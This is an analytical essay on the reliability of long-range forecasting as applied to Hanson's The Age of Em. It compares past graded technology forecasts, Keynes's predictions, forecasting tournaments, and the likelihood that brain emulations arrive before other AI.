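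He may be right about wishful thinking, but checking whether a forecast sounds like a casebook only tests its style. The forecasters in Istanbul also had something concrete to think about, which made their estimates less consistent. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can help people imagine possibilities and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

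A better argument for detail is that it exposes mistakes. Hanson writes that emulations never get physically sick, so they can't use illness as an excuse to avoid social obligations. This puzzled Caplan because the book also discusses "software rot". He also questioned the comparison between biological humans and retirees, since Hanson expects the whole era to end within a year or two. Caplan could raise these objections without an actual emulation to study, but only because Hanson's claims were specific.

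Details also let readers change one assumption and follow the consequences. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes that would radically alter the outcome, such as those that would make emulations' lives precious or slow the pace of change. With a vague scenario, it would be hard to tell whether anything had changed.

The scenario doesn't have to be likely for the predictions to be useful. Hanson argues in *FT Reviews Age of Em* that if a hundred books about future scenarios are worth having, some can analyse scenarios with only a 1% chance of happening. McCluskey writes on Bayesian Investor that the scenario is worth thinking about even if its probability is well below 50%. He was often tempted to call Hanson overconfident, but thought many more caveats would have made the book annoying to read.

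Hanson's imagined comparison with other social scientists could be run as a real experiment. Baum suspects that different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic. If ten economists separately worked through the same premises and nine predicted low wages but only two predicted early rising, readers would know which details came from the theory rather than from the person applying it.

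## The record of comparable forecasts

Nobody can score *The Age of Em* until emulations exist, but researchers have graded many older forecasts, and Hanson appeals to this record. In a passage that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson defends trying to foresee the distant future. He lists several forecasts he thinks did well, and says such efforts are rare partly because forecasters get little reward for them.

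### Hanson's precedents

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or better. About 45 of the 100 were accurate by this standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

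Hanson reports this result as 80% correct for computers and communication and 50% correct for other technology. The first figure is right, but 50% was the highest accuracy in any other field. If computers and communication made up a fifth of the list, for example, only about 36% of the remaining forecasts were accurate.

Albright thinks the computing forecasts did better because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Hanson's other example of a reliable forecast, the falling cost of batteries and solar cells, also extends a measured trend. These cases support Hanson's assumption that hardware will be cheap, but there is no similar trend to extend for the personality of the typical worker.

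Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. He considers a milder reading but thinks they probably meant this literally. They put the odds of innovations on a second, "less likely" list at up to five to one in favour, so they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83%. Hanson claims much less for his own predictions.

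Hanson also cites Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), who compared the predicted and actual dates of about a thousand technology milestones. By his account, the forecasts beat random guessing even 10 to 25 years ahead, whatever method was used. A related paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. It also reports that expert forecasts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

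Random guessing is a low standard, so it helps to know how often long-range forecasts are right. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored predictions made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents chosen by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by at most 30% of the forecast period, so a 1990 prediction for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team could check, 152 succeeded.

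Mullins found about the same success rate for forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty, but the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The team left out more than 300 forecasts for lack of time or evidence.

Most of these forecasts looked much less far into the future than Hanson's. His oldest precedent is a 1900 article by John Watkins describing life a century later. Hanson says Watkins forecast many basic features of society well, but Alexander counts only eight of the 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly expected telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples, the end of all surface transport in cities, and the extermination of animals and insects. Alexander observes that Watkins's correct predictions were usually of technology slightly beyond what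 already existed.

| Forecasts | How they were graded | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright's panel | about 45% |
| Those about computers and communication | Albright's panel | about 80% |
| 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book | Mullins's 30% rule | 12 (38%) |
| All 435 forecasts that Mullins checked | 30% rule | 152 (35%) |
| Those about technology | 30% rule | 47 of 128 (37%) |
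| Those about the economy | 30% rule | 17 of 91 (19%) |
| Those based on trends in numerical data | 30% rule | 38 of 80 (48%) |
| Those based on scenarios and gaming | 30% rule | 40 of 133 (30%) |
| Those based on expert opinion | 30% rule | 10 of 61 (16%) |
| Watkins's 28 predictions | Alexander's judgement | 8 (29%) |

The predictions in the economy row did poorly, but Mullins couldn't tell whether the subject or the method was the cause, because more than half of those predictions came from scenarios. Hanson's book is an economist's forecast, and it is closer to a scenario than to a trend analysis.

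A forecaster's score also depends on who does the grading. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his predictions for 2009 to be entirely correct. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, gave Kurzweil 7%. They may not have graded exactly the same predictions, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust forecasters who grade their own work. Hanson's last precedent has this weakness. He says participants in Xanadu, a hypertext project he worked on from 1984 to 1993, correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. They may well have, but we can't tell how much they got wrong without a list of everything they expected.

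### Forecasts of values

Hardly any of the graded forecasts are about what people will be like. Mullins's categories were technology, the economy, demographics, energy, the environment and natural resources. We can check a population forecast against a census, but to check whether people care more about honour than they used to, we would need their answers to the same survey questions decades apart.

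The few forecasts about ways of life have a poor record. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields, and the panel accepted no more than half of the forecasts in "lifestyle". The economist John Kay thinks Kahn and Wiener expected too much change in almost everything except electronics. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he writes that anyone who had projected the 1966 pace of change forward would have expected far more change in lifestyles, materials, transport and medicines than happened. He adds that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them, so even a forecast about devices can fail because of what people value. Watkins wrongly predicted that a person unable to walk ten miles at a stretch would "be regarded as a weakling".

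People can also miss large changes. In a class recorded as *Counterfactual History* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasts, said that people find it very hard to imagine surprises that involve changes in human nature. One participant gave the example of same-sex marriage. In Gallup's polls, support for it in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, a change that would have been hard to predict from wages or technology. As an example of predicting a large change that didn't happen, Tetlock mentioned that Karl Marx came close to predicting the end of religion.

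This record applies to only part of Hanson's forecast. He predicts that poverty will bring back the values of farmers, which means that people's attitudes will change with their circumstances, and forecasts of that kind have often failed. But his prediction that most emulations will be exceptionally able is about whom employers will copy, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. None of the graded forecasts resembles it, because no employer has ever been able to copy a worker.

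### Keynes on his grandchildren

The closest precedent for Hanson's method is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Like Hanson, Keynes started from a simple economic argument, used it to predict how much people would work, and then predicted their morals.

Keynes pointed out that capital growing by 2% a year grows more than sevenfold in a century. He therefore expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times as high by 2030, provided there were no important wars or population growth. The forecast was bold for the start of the Depression, but it required average growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and it came true early. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person in 2008 was more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and about five times in the United States,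 despite a world war and substantial population growth.

Keynes then predicted that people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Full-time workers in Britain worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and now work about 37. People also start work later and spend longer in retirement, so their lifetime working hours have fallen further. But a fifteen-hour week will not be normal by 2030.

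An invented example shows Keynes's mistake. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour and works 40 hours a week. If the wage rises to $50, eight hours of work will buy everything that 40 hours used to buy. Keynes expected people to take most of the gain as free time. But each hour off now means giving up $50 instead of $10, and there are many new things to spend the money on. Someone who cuts back to 32 hours has an extra day off each week and four times as much to spend, and most people have chosen something like this.

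Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that they satisfy only by getting ahead of their neighbours. He admitted that the second kind might be insatiable, but he didn't change his forecast much as a result. Becker and Rayo (2008), in *Why Keynes Underestimated Consumption and Overestimated Leisure for the Long Run*, suggest that he generalised from the wrong people, the English gentlemen he knew, who had plenty of money and worked little. Their money was mostly inherited, so they gave up little income by not working, whereas a modern lawyer who takes the afternoon off gives up a lot. Caplan likewise accuses Hanson of generalising from the wrong group of people.

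Keynes's prediction about morals has been the least accurate. He thought that once wealth no longer mattered much, people would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and leave it to specialists in mental disease. Many people criticise greed today, as they did in 1930, but few consider wanting a higher salary an illness.

Keynes did well on output, badly on hours and worst on morals. One essay can't establish a general rule, but Hanson's argument has similar steps, from wages to working hours to values. His prediction about hours is safer than Keynes's was because it doesn't depend on what emulations want. An emulation whose pay barely covers its hardware can't afford a fifteen-hour week. No similar budget constraint supports his prediction about values. Hanson expects poverty to change people's morals, much as Keynes expected wealth to, but economics doesn't explain how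 either change would happen.

### Social scientists in forecasting tournaments

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) provides the best recent evidence about social scientists as forecasters. In 2020 the Collaborative gave teams of social scientists several years of monthly American data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, ideological preferences, and racial and gender bias. Each team predicted the next twelve months for the subjects it chose. The first round had 86 teams, and a second round six months later had 120, which could use the new data.

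The researchers compared these forecasts with three simple statistical models: the historical average, a continuation of the linear trend, and a random walk, in which values change unpredictably from their latest level. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, which was unusually hard to predict. But the teams were forecasting only a year ahead, for their own society, with data on the exact quantity they were predicting. Hanson has none of these advantages. The teams that did better tended to use simpler models, rely on past data and include people from several disciplines.

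Tetlock's research covers longer periods. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock 2011) describes his study of about 280 experts who made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than an algorithm that predicted more of the same. Tetlock said at his 2015 class that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance five years ahead, and that those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation. In a later tournament, his best forecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. That is an impressive improvement, but 400 days is short compared with a century.

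Hanson could answer, with some justification, that political events depend on accidents, while he is forecasting slow economic forces. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead at things that rarely change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects, and it isn't obvious in advance which ones.

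In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg doubts that economists or other social scientists have much useful to say about the future of what they study. He thinks reasoning about a field's future often takes fundamentally different expertise from working in it. He makes an exception for reliable universal rules, and agrees with Hanson that social science has more of these than outsiders believe. The Forecasting Collaborative's results don't entirely support him, because teams with expertise in a subject were somewhat more accurate on it. Sandberg's exception plausibly covers Hanson's claim that entry drives pay down to cost, but not Hanson's claim that productive people get up early.

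Tetlock also found that accuracy varied with a forecaster's style of thinking. The experts he calls hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere and are very sure of themselves, did worse than chance. Those he calls foxes, who use many tools and hedge a lot, did modestly better. Hanson has traits of both. He borrows from dozens of fields and often uses phrases like "weakly suggests" in his book, but he relies on competition almost everywhere.

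### Whether emulations would come first

Most of the book's forecasts depend on one about technology, that emulations will arrive well before other AI reaches human ability.

Hanson's estimate that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries came from asking experienced researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10%.

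Alexander objects that Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, in favour of informal conversations. Hanson didn't ask any neuroscientists the equivalent question about emulation, and relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists. Alexander also doesn't see why AI research should continue at its old pace as the economy grows and the field gets more money. Hanson argues in the book that extra funding usually brings much less than a proportionate increase in progress, but Alexander found that the source for this was about government spending on crop research.

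The time remaining depends heavily on whether progress speeds up. If the field had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, as the researchers estimated, the rest would take another 380 years at a constant speed, but less than 70 if the speed doubled every twenty years. The researchers were also estimating their progress towards a goal none of them had seen, so even the 5% was largely a guess.

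Alexander also argues from history, noting that engineers built cars without copying muscles and that the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. He thinks Hanson underestimates how hard it is to copy biology, and points out that in 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few hundred neurons.

Emulation research has progressed since then. In 2024 Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used the map to build a simplified simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed, but it treats all neurons as the same simple kind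 of unit and doesn't learn. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and by late 2026 nobody had emulated even a mouse brain.

Other AI has advanced much faster. By late 2026, firms were paying for general-purpose AI systems that could do a good deal of programming, mathematics and office work. These systems still make mistakes that a competent person wouldn't, and people disagree about how close they are to human ability overall. But Hanson's premise would hold only if AI stalled for decades while brain scanning and modelling caught up, which now looks unlikely.

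Hanson wasn't the only one to expect slower progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025. AI researchers' estimates are unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

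In December 2016, a few months after the book appeared, Hanson wrote in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he expected excitement about machine learning to fade as earlier waves of excitement about automation had. His recent posts on cultural drift discuss AIs and emulations together, and their argument doesn't depend on which comes first. That change of emphasis is sensible, but the most detailed part of his book still describes a world that has become much less likely.

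### The method without emulations

Hanson got funding to try using the same method to forecast a society dominated by software that isn't copied from a brain, in case such software arrives first. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes the grant, which was recommended in June 2016 and was worth $277,435 over three years, including a small addition in 2017. Open Philanthropy hoped the work would lead to a book. It thought Hanson was particularly well suited to the project, though it didn't agree with everything in *The Age of Em*.

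His proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, keeps much of the old procedure. He would assume that AI reaches human level as software tools steadily accumulate, with no single group in control, and work out the social consequences. In the first year he would collect the best models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much programmers' productivity varies. In the second he would describe near-human AI in terms of those models, and in the third he would prepare the results for a wider audience. He thought the forecasts could plausibly match those about emulations in number and detail.

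He also expected the transition to AI to be easier to follow than the transition to an emulation economy, because software far below human level is already useful. A half-finished emulation is worth almost nothing, so the change to an emulation economy would be abrupt and hard to predict. This is a good point, but it also counts against his belief that emulations would come first. Companies can sell each improvement in ordinary AI and spend the money on the next one, while a brain emulation project has little to sell until it is nearly finished.

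Open Philanthropy's main worry was that advanced AI might be very different from other software, and to a large extent it is. Today's leading systems get most of their abilities from training on huge amounts of data, using expensive computers. A model of the cost of writing and maintaining code leaves out most of what determines the cost of such a system.

No book on the subject seems to have appeared. Hanson did publish a narrower statistical study with Keller Scholl, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), which used about 1,500 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They found that the same features of jobs predicted automation throughout the period, and that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. They saw no sign yet of an automation revolution. Their data end before companies started selling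 the current kind of AI, so the study offers little evidence about what such systems will do.

The proposal's plan for studying AI includes models of costs and productivity, but nothing to replace the research on human personality, ageing and fatigue that Hanson used for emulations. To predict what AI workers would want, he would need to know how their developers train them, which he could not learn from surveys of successful humans.
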